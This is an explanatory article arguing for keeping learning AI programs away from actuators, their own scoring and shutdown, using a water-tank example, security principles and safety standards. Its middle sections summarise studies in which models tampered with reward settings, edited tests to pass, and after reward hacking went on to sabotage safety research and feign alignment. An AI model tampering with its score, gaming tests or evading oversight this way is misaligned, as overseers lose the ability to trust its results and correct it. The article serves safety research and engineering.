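# Keeping Learning Programs Away from Control Functions: Isolation as a Safety Requirement for AI

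## What separating a learner from a control function means

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a machine-learning program gets its behaviour from data or feedback. Its behaviour keeps changing as long as it keeps learning, so last week's tests were run on a slightly different program. Many engineers and writers on AI safety hold that such a program should have no access to the functions that run a machine or a network, or to those that set the program's own limits. Parts of this idea are older than modern AI. Industrial plants have long kept emergency equipment separate from the everyday controls, and in the 1970s computer scientists worked out rules for running a program that nobody fully trusts.

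A *learner* is a program whose behaviour still changes in response to data or feedback. A *fixed model* is the result of that learning, once engineers freeze its parameters and install it. A *control function* is anything that acts on the world or on the system's own limits, including motors and valves (actuators), credentials, monitors, the shutdown switch and the score that steers training. A *safety function* is a control function whose only job is to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown.

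### How a program learns, and when it stops

Most AI today runs on neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by running examples through it. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples, the network usually does well on similar cases that were not in its training data, though nobody has written down the rule it follows.

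In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards without being given the right answers. After each action it receives a number, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that brought high numbers become more likely. To learn this way, the program has to try actions whose value it doesn't know and register the results. Researchers call this *exploration*, and it is awkward around machinery because some of the untried actions will be bad.

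Large AI models go through both kinds of learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, then refine it with reward and other methods, and only then deploy it. The deployed model is fixed. When somebody asks it to plan a trip, it applies what it has learned, and its weights don't change.

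A system can also keep learning after installation, while it does its real job. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) calls this continuous learning and defines it as incremental training on an ongoing basis during a system's operation phase. A plainer name is *learning in operation*.

Commercial practice often falls in between. Developers gather feedback from users, retrain the model on their own computers and release a new version, so the public uses a series of fixed models while the learner stays on the developers' computers. An *agent*, an AI model that acts in several steps through tools such as a command line or a browser, is harder to place if it keeps notes from one job to the next. Its weights stay fixed, but its notes from earlier jobs change its behaviour.

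### The water tank

In *Water Tank Custom Simulink Environment for Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial from the engineering software company MathWorks, a program learns how far to open the inlet of a water tank to keep the level on target. The learner receives the height of the water, the gap between that height and the target, and the running total of the gap over time. It sends out one number between 0 and 1, which sets the inflow. At each step it gets 10 points if the level is within 0.1 of the target and loses 1 point if it is not. If the tank runs dry or the level reaches 20, the learner loses a further 100 points and the run ends. The simulator then picks a new starting level and target at random and begins again.

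MathWorks' *Control Water Level in a Tank Using a DDPG Agent* limits training to 5,000 runs of 100 one-second steps. The learner begins with random weights. To explore, the software adds a small random disturbance to the inflow commands and shrinks it as the runs go by. Training stops when the average score in test runs reaches 900 out of a possible 1,000. Engineers would install the trained network, a set of 776 numbers that turns three readings into one command, with the disturbance switched off. From a starting level of 1, with a target of 10, this network scored 978, which works out to 98 of the 100 steps on target. Any overflow during training happened in a simulator and took 100 points off the score.

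The tutorial's tank has no emergency valve, but one could be added to the supply pipe, with its own float switch to close it when the water level reaches 18. The valve would involve no learning. It would be a safety function, unlike the inflow control, although both act on the same water.

If the ordinary control lets the tank run too high once a year and the valve fails to close one time in fifty, the tank overflows about once in fifty years. If a new controller runs the tank too high every week, the same valve lets it overflow about once a year. For this reason, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive asks designers to consider how often the ordinary controls fail as well as how often the safety system does. Both overflow rates also assume that the two failures are independent. The valve needs its own float switch because, if it shares a level sensor with the controller, a sensor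 stuck at "half full" makes the controller overfill the tank and also keeps the valve open.

British regulators wrote this kind of independence into policy after December 2005, when an overfilled petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot released a vapour cloud that exploded. Their policy, posted online by the British pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025), calls for automatic overfill prevention that is "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system" and has a safety integrity level (SIL) of at least 1. Industrial safety standards grade SILs from 1 to 4, and higher grades require a lower rate of dangerous failure.

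### Four places for a boundary

In the tank example, "keep the learner away from control" covers several different arrangements, and a plant can have one without the others.

The plainest boundary is between the learner and the actuators. In its strict form, the learner's commands go to a simulated tank and never to the real inlet. *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Effective PI Controller Tuning* (Manimozhi, 2025) describes a looser form, in which a learner tunes a conventional controller for industrial water tanks. The controller computes the inflow from the present error and the accumulated error, each scaled by a multiplier that the learner sets. The learner controls the inlet only indirectly, but a bad pair of multipliers can still flood the tank.

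A boundary can also run **between the learner and its own monitor, score and shutdown**. In the MathWorks simulation, one block contains the learner, another computes the reward and a third decides when to stop the run. The learner receives the reward only as a number and cannot edit the formula, which is where the engineers put their safety requirement. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, list translating safety requirements into reward signals among the difficulties of using learned components for control. For the tank, the safety requirement is translated into just "minus 100". A learner with write access to the reward block could get a high score without controlling any water. Raising the score by changing how it is computed, instead of doing the task, is called *score tampering*. A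 program whose only output is a number between 0 and 1 has no such access, but an agent with a command line may well have it if the scoring script is on the same machine.

At the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, the people who ran the plant could also adjust its emergency stop. Backup probes near the rim were meant to shut the plant down if water touched them. Employees of the power company, Ameren, told investigators that the probes had been moved so high that the water never reached them in December 2005, when the reservoir overfilled and collapsed, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). Tripping the probes stopped the pumps abruptly and strained the equipment, so the operators had an ordinary reason to dislike false alarms. A learner whose score drops at every emergency stop is in a similar position, and if it can move the probes, training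 can favour moving them.

Another boundary separates **the update process from the installed system**. Bensalem and colleagues treat data preparation, training, checking before use and deployment as separate phases of a learned component's life. For the tank, training produces a file of 776 numbers, and the boundary consists of rules about who may copy that file to the plant and after which tests. The plant then runs each model unchanged until the next one is installed, whereas without the boundary each new measurement can change the live controller, which is learning in operation. Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers work on these components iteratively and aim at continuous improvement, so there is usually more than one version, and the rules apply again to each.

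The last boundary is **between the training environment and outside networks**. The tank learner hardly needs it, because it consists of 776 numbers used to compute a flow rate and has no way to use an internet connection. Agents need it more, because their developers give them browsers, memory and a computer interface. Training an agent means letting it try out commands on a working computer, and its exploration can extend to anything that computer can reach. The usual safeguard is a *sandbox*, an enclosed computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact.

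So calling a learner "isolated" does not fully specify what it is isolated from. A fixed model with full control of the inlet is on the right side of the update boundary, but nothing separates it from the actuators. A learner in a sealed simulator may still share a disk with its own scoring script.

### Two ideas from computer security

Much of the later vocabulary comes from two papers on shared computers, and neither has learning programs in view.

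The word "confinement" goes back to Lampson (1973), *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program might do the job badly, or it might pass the data to the program's owner. Bad work shows up as wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson's problem was how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak the data.

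Lampson thought "total isolation", under which a program may make no calls on any other program, was "quite impractical", though sufficient, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead to confine any untrusted program that the confined program calls, and to have the operating system, which must be trusted, block each remaining channel. He listed three kinds of channel: storage that outsiders can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and "covert channels" not intended for communication, such as the load that a program puts on the machine. Blocking them can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting how much information can get through if the customer will accept some leakage. He conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

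Writers on AI who borrow Lampson's term "confinement" mostly fear a program that acts on the outside world, whereas Lampson feared one that passes information to its owner. Lampson also assumed that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. He considered this easy to enforce, and it was for the programs he had in mind. A learner that trains on what it sees can't meet this condition, because it keeps what it learns.

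*Least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They were concerned with machines that many people use at once, where anyone, including an otherwise legitimate user, might read information without permission, alter it, or stop others from using it. In the penetration exercises that they knew of, users of general-purpose systems had always managed to get at information they had no right to. Nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

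Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if a question of misuse comes up. A companion principle is to deny access by default, so that a designer has to justify each permission and any access the designer overlooks stays denied. Under these principles, the tank learner may read the level and send a flow rate, but it gets no connection to the emergency valve and no password for the plant network.

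Saltzer and Schroeder presented the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Learners add a difficulty because someone has to know beforehand what the job requires. That is easy with a tank, but it may not be with an agent told to fix whatever is wrong with a piece of software.

### Five views

Safety engineers in the tradition of industrial standards would let only a finished, tested, fixed model set the inflow. Others would let the learner set it while still learning, as long as a *guard* (a simple, checked component) can overrule its commands and a simple, proven *backup controller* can take over. Security engineers tend to confine the learner to a sandbox, with as few permissions as the task allows. Some writers on AI doubt that any of this will work in the long run, because they expect a capable enough learner to escape any enclosure. Some researchers in robotics and control hold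 that a learner has to practise on the real tank, because in a simulator it learns only how the simulator behaves.

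## The argument for separation and the comparison with untrained users

The five views all respond to one argument, and they differ over how much of it to accept. Written out in steps, it runs like this:

1. A learner gets much of its information about an action by taking it, so while it learns it will take some bad ones.
2. Training strengthens whatever raises the score. If the learner can reach the score, or the monitors and shutdown that affect it, then changing them may be what raises it.
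3. Test results describe the version that engineers tested, and learning keeps replacing that version.
4. Some control functions can do harm that nobody can undo, or can disable the means of noticing harm.
5. Nobody should get the use of such a function before showing that they can handle it safely.
6. Therefore a program that is still learning should have no access to control functions.

The steps about exploration, scores and test results are factual claims that engineers can check. The rule about permission is a judgement, which people usually defend by comparing the learning program to someone using a dangerous tool for the first time.

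The conclusion goes a little further than the steps above it, which only support keeping a learner away from functions that can do irreversible harm when no other safeguard would prevent it. A learner could still be allowed to act under a guard, or to practise where mistakes do little harm. The steps also support different boundaries. Exploration is a reason to keep the learner from controlling the valves, while tampering is a reason to keep it away from its own score, and someone could accept either reason without the other.

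### Finding out by doing

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a simple method of exploration. At each step the program takes the action that looks best so far, except that with some small probability it takes a random one. If that probability is 1% and the program acts once a second, about 864 of its 86,400 daily actions are random. If one in a thousand of the available actions does damage, the program will randomly pick a damaging one about six times a week.

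The tank learner can flood its simulated tank any number of times, but a real drone can't learn by crashing thousands of times, as the same text points out.

The harm a random action does depends on the machine. One random second of inflow barely moves the level in a large tank, and the next command can correct it. A random command to a circuit breaker, or from an account with permission to delete files, may be irreversible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of practical research problems, argues that cleverer exploration could be worse than random exploration, because a program that follows one bad plan for a long time can do more harm than scattered mistakes. A learner that tests the inlet by holding it open for ten minutes will probably flood the floor, but one that opens it for 600 random seconds spread over a day probably won't.

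Designers can often keep a learning program safe by giving it rules about what is dangerous. *Concrete Problems* has the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but a program that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways to list. A person could instead approve each risky action. At 864 random actions a day, that person would get a request every 100 seconds, day and night, unless the program could identify which of its experiments were risky.

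*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) treats the question of whether a learner can find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them as a mathematical problem. On each round, the learner sees a situation and either abstains, which scores exactly 0, or commits, which means running a policy it already has. Committing can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner sees only the result of what it did, so it can't learn anything by abstaining. Its *regret* is the difference between its total score and that of a perfect chooser.

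Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from the cases the policy handles well, and they let the possible loss grow with this distance. If very unfamiliar situations turn up often enough that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always commits on its first turn can have infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms of this type do commit on the first turn, since they begin by trying every action once.

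Even caution cannot guarantee good results if every situation is far from anything familiar and committing is either always good or always terrible, with no sign of which. A learner that never commits loses out on every round if committing is good, but one that commits even once takes a huge loss if it is terrible. In the proof, the distance from familiar situations grows with the number of rounds, so the loss from a single mistake is about as large as the loss from abstaining on every round, and no algorithm can do well in both cases.

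A method between these extremes works if similar situations give similar results. The learner commits only inside a trusted region around the familiar cases, and only where the evidence doesn't already show harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of inputs rises, so it is most useful for systems with few inputs, such as the water tank, which has three. A power grid has far more, and some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to abstain at all. The claim that learners must make bad mistakes is therefore too strong as a universal law, but it looks about right for the kinds of system people worry about.

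### Tampering with the score

Exploration matters less if the learner soon settles on good behaviour, and whether it does depends on the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when a learner would gain from changing the score itself.

They distinguish the score the designer intends from the one the computer calculates. S denotes the state of the world at some moment, and Θ denotes the current settings of the scoring program. The learner receives R(S; Θ), but the designer cares about R(S; Θ\*), where Θ\* denotes the intended settings. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the total score it receives. If its actions can alter Θ, it can raise that total either by improving the state of the world or by changing the settings.

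Everitt and colleagues look for incentives to tamper by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. A learner, however capable, can have an incentive to tamper with the settings only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through the settings, to the score. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists. In the diagram, isolating the scoring program means deleting the arrow from the learner's actions to that program.

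The running example is a grid in which the learner pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. Two floor tiles hold these values, and stepping on a tile flips the sign of its value. The program wrongly rewards rocks until the learner visits a user who corrects the program. The best policy for an ordinary learner is to set both values to +1 and then deliver everything it can push.

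A learner can also corrupt the scoring program's input without touching the program itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In the water tank example, the learner would interfere with the level sensor. A boundary around the scoring program doesn't prevent this, because the false reading arrives through the normal channel.

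Everitt and colleagues would rather remove the learner's incentive to tamper than isolate or encrypt the scoring process, which they don't expect to keep working as learners become more capable. In one design, the learner judges all its future plans by its current settings, so changing the settings later doesn't improve a plan's score. If the learner takes into account that new settings would change its own later behaviour, it protects the current ones even from correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and delivers rocks. If it ignores that effect, it lets the user correct it and delivers diamonds. Their designs also rely on assumptions, for instance that the settings affect the world only through the learner's actions.

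This argument is about the theoretically optimal policy. In practice, training reinforces tampering only if the learner discovers it, so whether that happens must be tested by experiment.

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models, the large networks behind chatbots, on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and then gave them a task in which they could rewrite their own reward function. The models sometimes did so, in under 1% of cases, although their training had never included it. Neither further training against gaming nor training to be harmless removed the behaviour; at best, they made it rarer. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), who summarise the experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence "weakly plausible", mainly because such a sequence of tasks may not arise in ordinary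 training. The models are also old by now.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a cleaner experiment. The learner gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. The puzzle is in one file and the test that produces the score is in another, and the learner may edit both. The experimenters check the arithmetic separately and keep that result out of the training, so they can count exactly how often a high score is false.

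Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six only got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the resistant models preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Several then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, but another never took it up. So access to the test didn't make tampering inevitable, and a lot depended on what the learner had seen before. Developers who train on another model's output may not know what is in it, which is a reason not to rely on a learner's good record so far.

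A November 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic raised a different worry, about what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from production training, where a model could earn the reward without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to do this went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to share their trainers' aims.

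Jose and Stastny then reproduced the effect in a small setting. They trained an open model with 70 billion weights on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to pass regardless. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of the 24 training steps. They then tested the models in other scenarios, including one in which a model could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. The misalignment scores for the cheating runs, averaged over ten measures, were between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise.

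Their other result complicates the case for separation. When the instructions stated that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, the model still cheated, but its behaviour elsewhere stayed about as good as that of models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from such instructions. The spread seems to depend partly on what the model associates with cheating, and not only on its access to the score. Conveying the same message beforehand through training documents made things worse, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. So where developers can find the loophole, closing it looks like the more dependable fix.

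Finding every weakness in the boundary around the score takes work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single training run, some of them for tasks that had given away the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a separate agent to probe the training environments for weaknesses, tightening the access restrictions, and repeating this until the agent found nothing more. Both teams also kept checking during training, so in current practice the boundary needs repair for as long as the learner is training.

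Even a perfect boundary does not guarantee a correct score, because faulty code can pass tests that nobody has tampered with. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked for this by having AI models look for faulty bug fixes that would still pass the official tests of 49 programming tasks. An older model found one for 22.4% of the tasks and a newer model for 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 examples that had passed their tests and been used to train a coding agent. A model review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong.

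More training doesn't reliably make up for a bad score either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models small grid puzzles with a visible score and a hidden measure of safe behaviour. When they trained four smaller models on the puzzles, the visible score rose, but the hidden one did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to too little exploration. The models were competent from the start, so they settled on the first strategy that scored well and never found the safer one. This complicates the argument for separation, because the trial and error that makes a learner dangerous is also how it might find a safer way to do the job.

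### Why test results expire

If dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free run long enough that a program with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3. For a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours, t is about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one unit. A fleet of 342 units could accumulate those hours in a year, if none of them failed dangerously.

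*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) examines when engineers may rely on such a record. It cites 300,000 hours without dangerous failure for a claim to SIL 1, the lowest industrial safety grade. The formula gives that figure for a rate of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The mathematics holds only if similar units run in a representative environment, someone records every failure, and the units stay the same. After a bug fix, Schäbe and Braband write, engineers usually have to regard the component as a different one.

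The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows that a clean record can be misleading. It gave massive overdoses to patients in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that the machines had run without trouble for about 50,000 hours before the first incident, a sixth of what a SIL 1 claim needs. The faults had been in the software from the start but appeared only under particular conditions, such as an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds.

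For life-critical software, the required failure rates are even lower. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that confirming such rates would take an impractical amount of testing. They also found that estimating reliability from how failures become less frequent as engineers fix bugs doesn't solve this problem.

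When a program keeps changing, each version has less time to accumulate operating hours. If developers install a new version every month, each version runs for about 730 hours per unit. To reach 3 million hours before the next update, they would need about 4,100 units, all running without a dangerous failure. A program that learns during operation changes so often that each version accumulates hardly any hours. And if every unit learns from its own site, no two units are alike, so engineers can't pool their hours.

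*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives a reasonable reply to the demand for centuries of testing, using aircraft as its example. The Airbus A320 series had already flown more than 62 million flights, while the flight tests before certification might amount to a thousand. But when an aircraft type enters service, people need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet, not in the type's whole lifetime. Those months then add to the record, which, together with the initial confidence from the design process, supports a larger fleet for the next six. A developer could introduce a learned controller in the same gradual way, but the record from one period supports the next only if the program stays the same or the developer can show that an update did not change the relevant behaviour.

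Even if the program is frozen, evidence from its past use can stop applying when conditions change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance component from Ariane 4 that, according to Schäbe and Braband, had caused none of the earlier rocket's losses. But Ariane 5 flew a different path with greater horizontal acceleration, the component's computers crashed, and the test flight of June 1996 failed.

### The untrained user

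The remaining step, that permission should wait for proof of competence, is appealing because it matches ordinary experience with tools. *AI Can't Kill Us All Without a Few Idiots* (Zdziarski, 2026) compares it to teaching a child to cook. The child starts with a wooden knife and a play set, moves on to a small dull knife with a parent's hand on it, and gets a sharp one much later. Zdziarski, who writes about computer security, complains that AI companies hand experimental models the sharp knife and then lock the door. He would have them build practice tools that do nothing outside the test environment, so that a model that escaped could not use them to do harm. He admits that he cannot see what the companies do internally.

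Adults need training as well. Scott Smitelli wouldn't trust 90% of the general population to use a chainsaw safely, but he thinks most adults could learn with proper training and some supervised experience. One manufacturer's safety manual has 38 pages, and he counted warning triangles on 27 of them.

Widening access as evidence accumulates makes sense for a program, as it does for a cook. The driving instructor also has a counterpart in the mathematics of learning. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) starts from the point that an agent in a completely general environment can't guarantee its own safety, so it needs some outside guidance. In its design, a mentor takes over occasionally, and less often as time goes on. The mentor has to know one safe thing to do, but doesn't have to recognise every possible catastrophe.

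Judging competence is harder with a program, because an examiner who saw only its score could pass it even if it had misunderstood the task. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, the safe behaviour is to let an interruption happen, and one model got an excellent hidden score for doing so. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked straight into it, and concluded that it must have picked the object up.

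The comparison can mislead because trainees have common sense that a learning program may lack. A trainee cook already knows that knives cut and pans get hot, while the tank learner starts with no idea what a flood is. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about them. Choosing the book takes very little prior knowledge. Language models have presumably been trained on more safety manuals than any trainee has read, but in another of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, all four of the large models tested tended to take a short cut through a hazardous area, whether or not a supervisor was present. This is partly because the instructions hadn't stated the aim of the puzzle. In a separate puzzle, telling a model the aim helped a good deal, but it still did much worse than a stronger model that hadn't been told.

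Another difference is liability. An adult trainee picks up the chainsaw knowing that causing harm could mean losing a licence, paying damages or going to prison. These penalties don't deter a program. The comparison with a child still holds, since a small child isn't liable either and people hold the parent responsible for the knife. Zdziarski wants the law to treat AI companies in the same way and make them directly liable for harm that their agents cause. There is some precedent for holding a company responsible, rather than only the machine or its operator. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes a self-driving car accident for which the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A developer that is liable for the damage has a reason to restrict what the learner can reach, so this difference probably strengthens the case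 for separation.

The most serious difference is that licensed people stay roughly the same. They get tired or careless, and some forget what they learned, but a driver who passed the test in March is still much the same driver in June. Jose and Stastny's model changed after 24 steps of training on programming problems, and it changed in how it treated colleagues in an invented trading firm. A driving test that had to allow for this would need repeating after every piano lesson. With a fixed model the comparison errs in the other direction, because one examination covers every identical copy, which no human licence can do. (Any fault that the examiners miss is also in every copy.)

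*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a post by johnswentworth on the AI Alignment Forum, reverses the comparison, with the human as the untrained user and the AI as the tool. In the scenario, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works, and the user puts the plans online. The user never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, so the model never mentioned that it could. The post compares the user to a two-year-old playing on a table saw.

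Training users would not help much here, because people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, and they are least likely to know which safety questions to ask about those problems. johnswentworth prefers the approach of table saws that stop when the blade touches skin. The designers of such a saw have to consider the danger only once, while users of an ordinary saw have to consider it every time they switch it on.

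One can object that the same argument would apply to many technologies that have become safer while still relying on their users. People studied the accidents, wrote better instructions and built tools that catch mistakes. They could do the same with AI, and could also ask the model itself about the dangers. *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies* suggests that such disputes often come from different standards. One person calls a technology safe because trained professionals can handle it, another calls it dangerous because a malicious person could do great harm with it, and both can be right. But people can learn from accidents only if the early ones are small enough to recover from, and a set of plans can't be withdrawn once it is on the internet.

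The reversed comparison mainly shows what the separation rule does not cover. The model in the story only wrote a text, and a person with a garage did everything else. The model could therefore be a fixed one with no tools, no network connection and no access to its own score.

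## The view that only a finished, fixed model should reach control

Of the five views, this one is closest to what safety engineers already do. Its supporters would train the model away from the plant, test it, install it with its parameters frozen, and leave emergencies to separate, simpler equipment. They object to running a controller that has changed since it was tested, not to machine learning itself.

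IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a working group of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, shows how AI developers and safety engineers work in conflicting ways. AI developers usually improve a system gradually by letting it adapt to data that differ from its earlier data. Safety engineers want a system that does its job from the first day. After any change, they have to assess the impact, including side effects on neighbouring equipment, and verify the system again before it returns to service. A program that learns in operation keeps changing without pausing for these checks, so the working group considers such learning inconsistent with conventional safety standards wherever it can affect safety.

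Collecting data during operation is less of a problem. The plant can record everything the tank does, and engineers can train a new model on the recordings while the installed one stays unchanged. The IET's main concern is when newly learned behaviour takes effect. In lower-risk applications, it accepts learning after installation if the learning happens in a separate system with no influence on the plant and engineers verify each change before transferring it.

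Freezing the model solves only part of the problem, though. A safety function may fail on at most one demand in ten at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4, and testing alone can rarely confirm the stricter figures, for the same arithmetical reason that operating records take so long to build up. Engineers therefore also check the design, tracing each requirement to the part that fulfils it. They can't do this with a trained network, because no single one of the 776 numbers stops the tank from overflowing. The IET suggests applying the existing standards to every part of the system they fit, which is often most of it. For the rest, engineers can try to argue that some other method serves the same purpose. If they can't, they should keep the AI out of anything that affects safety.

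The working group thinks AI could also make a plant safer. A learned model might notice an attack or a failing machine sooner than a conventional alarm would. But the engineers would have to argue that the plant as a whole would be safer, and there is no agreed good practice yet for making that argument.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have their own versions of it. The software part of the current edition, from 2010, contains tables that grade programming techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, defines "not recommended" as strong advice against a technique, though engineers may still use it if they justify the choice. A dash means no recommendation either way.

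Two rows in the table on software architecture come up in arguments about learning: "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "Dynamic reconfiguration". Both have a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SILs 2, 3 and 4.

The title of the AI row refers only to a program that would diagnose or predict faults in a running system and work out what to do about them. The entry for dynamic reconfiguration is also narrow, covering the move of functions onto the remaining hardware when part of a computer fails. Neither entry describes a neural network that sets an inlet valve, or a camera system that looks for people near a press. Yet the standard is often read as advising against AI of any kind above SIL 1, for example in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices.

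*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, written by two specialists at a German institute for occupational safety for KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, reports that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on how to deal with AI. That seems right as a reading of the text, but the reasons for caution about reconfiguration apply quite well to learning programs. A safety system that rearranges itself while running is hard to test in every arrangement, and a program that rewrites its own weights has far more possible arrangements.

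The 2010 edition contains no general ban on AI and no method for approving it. An engineer could put a learned component into a SIL 3 function and document the reasons, if an assessor accepted them. For learning in operation, the more serious obstacle is the ordinary rule about modifications, which isn't specific to AI. It requires engineers to analyse and verify a change before they put it to use, and a continuously changing program can't meet that requirement.

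### Three uses of AI, and a new edition

In January 2024 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers usually call TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. It distinguishes three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

- **AI inside the safety function.** A learned model watches the tank through a camera and decides when to close the emergency valve.
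- **A conventional safety function around equipment that AI controls.** The trained network sets the inflow, and the float switch closes the valve if the level gets too high.
- **AI as a tool for designing the safety function.** Engineers use a model to write or check the valve's logic, and install only the finished logic.

People often argue about "AI in safety systems" without saying which of these uses they mean. The fixed-model view applies most strictly to the camera. With the float switch, the learned part can make mistakes without flooding the floor, as long as it doesn't make them too often and can't reach the valve. With the design tool, the plant doesn't need to contain anything learned, but a person still has to find the tool's errors.

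Verification of a model that learns in operation loses its value as the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, and ISO/IEC adds that the direction of that change also matters. A model that keeps learning from a plant gets most of its data from ordinary days, which strengthens its response to ordinary conditions at the expense of rare ones. If the tank is in danger for ten seconds a year, only about one in three million readings comes from those seconds. Continued learning could improve the controller's average performance for years while making it worse in an emergency, which is the situation a safety function exists for.

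The 2024 report also sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. The German specialists criticised this scheme while the report was still a draft. They argued that it left out the particular features of each technology and classified AI by its fit with existing standards, even though the report was being written because those standards did not cover AI. They also objected that the grading of uses did not reflect how dangerous the whole system was.

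The draft third edition of IEC 61508 nevertheless uses the classes. In the text that the British standards body BSI published for comment, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard applies without additions to class I software, but applies to class II only in combination with the additional requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft includes only a note that engineers can apply the idea of a SIL to the hardware on which such software runs. A program that keeps learning in a safety function would probably fall into class III, since nobody has an accepted way to verify it.

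None of this is in force yet, and engineers have the 2010 tables until the third edition appears. Voting on its general part closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) was still listed as in development. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date. The companion specification will set requirements for the same three uses of AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for its first part. A later part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. The standards are moving towards admitting some learned components under extra conditions.

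### Advice for plants and utilities

Standards for safety functions do not cover most of a plant, including the ordinary controls and the office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* offers voluntary guidance for these parts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology (OT) means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

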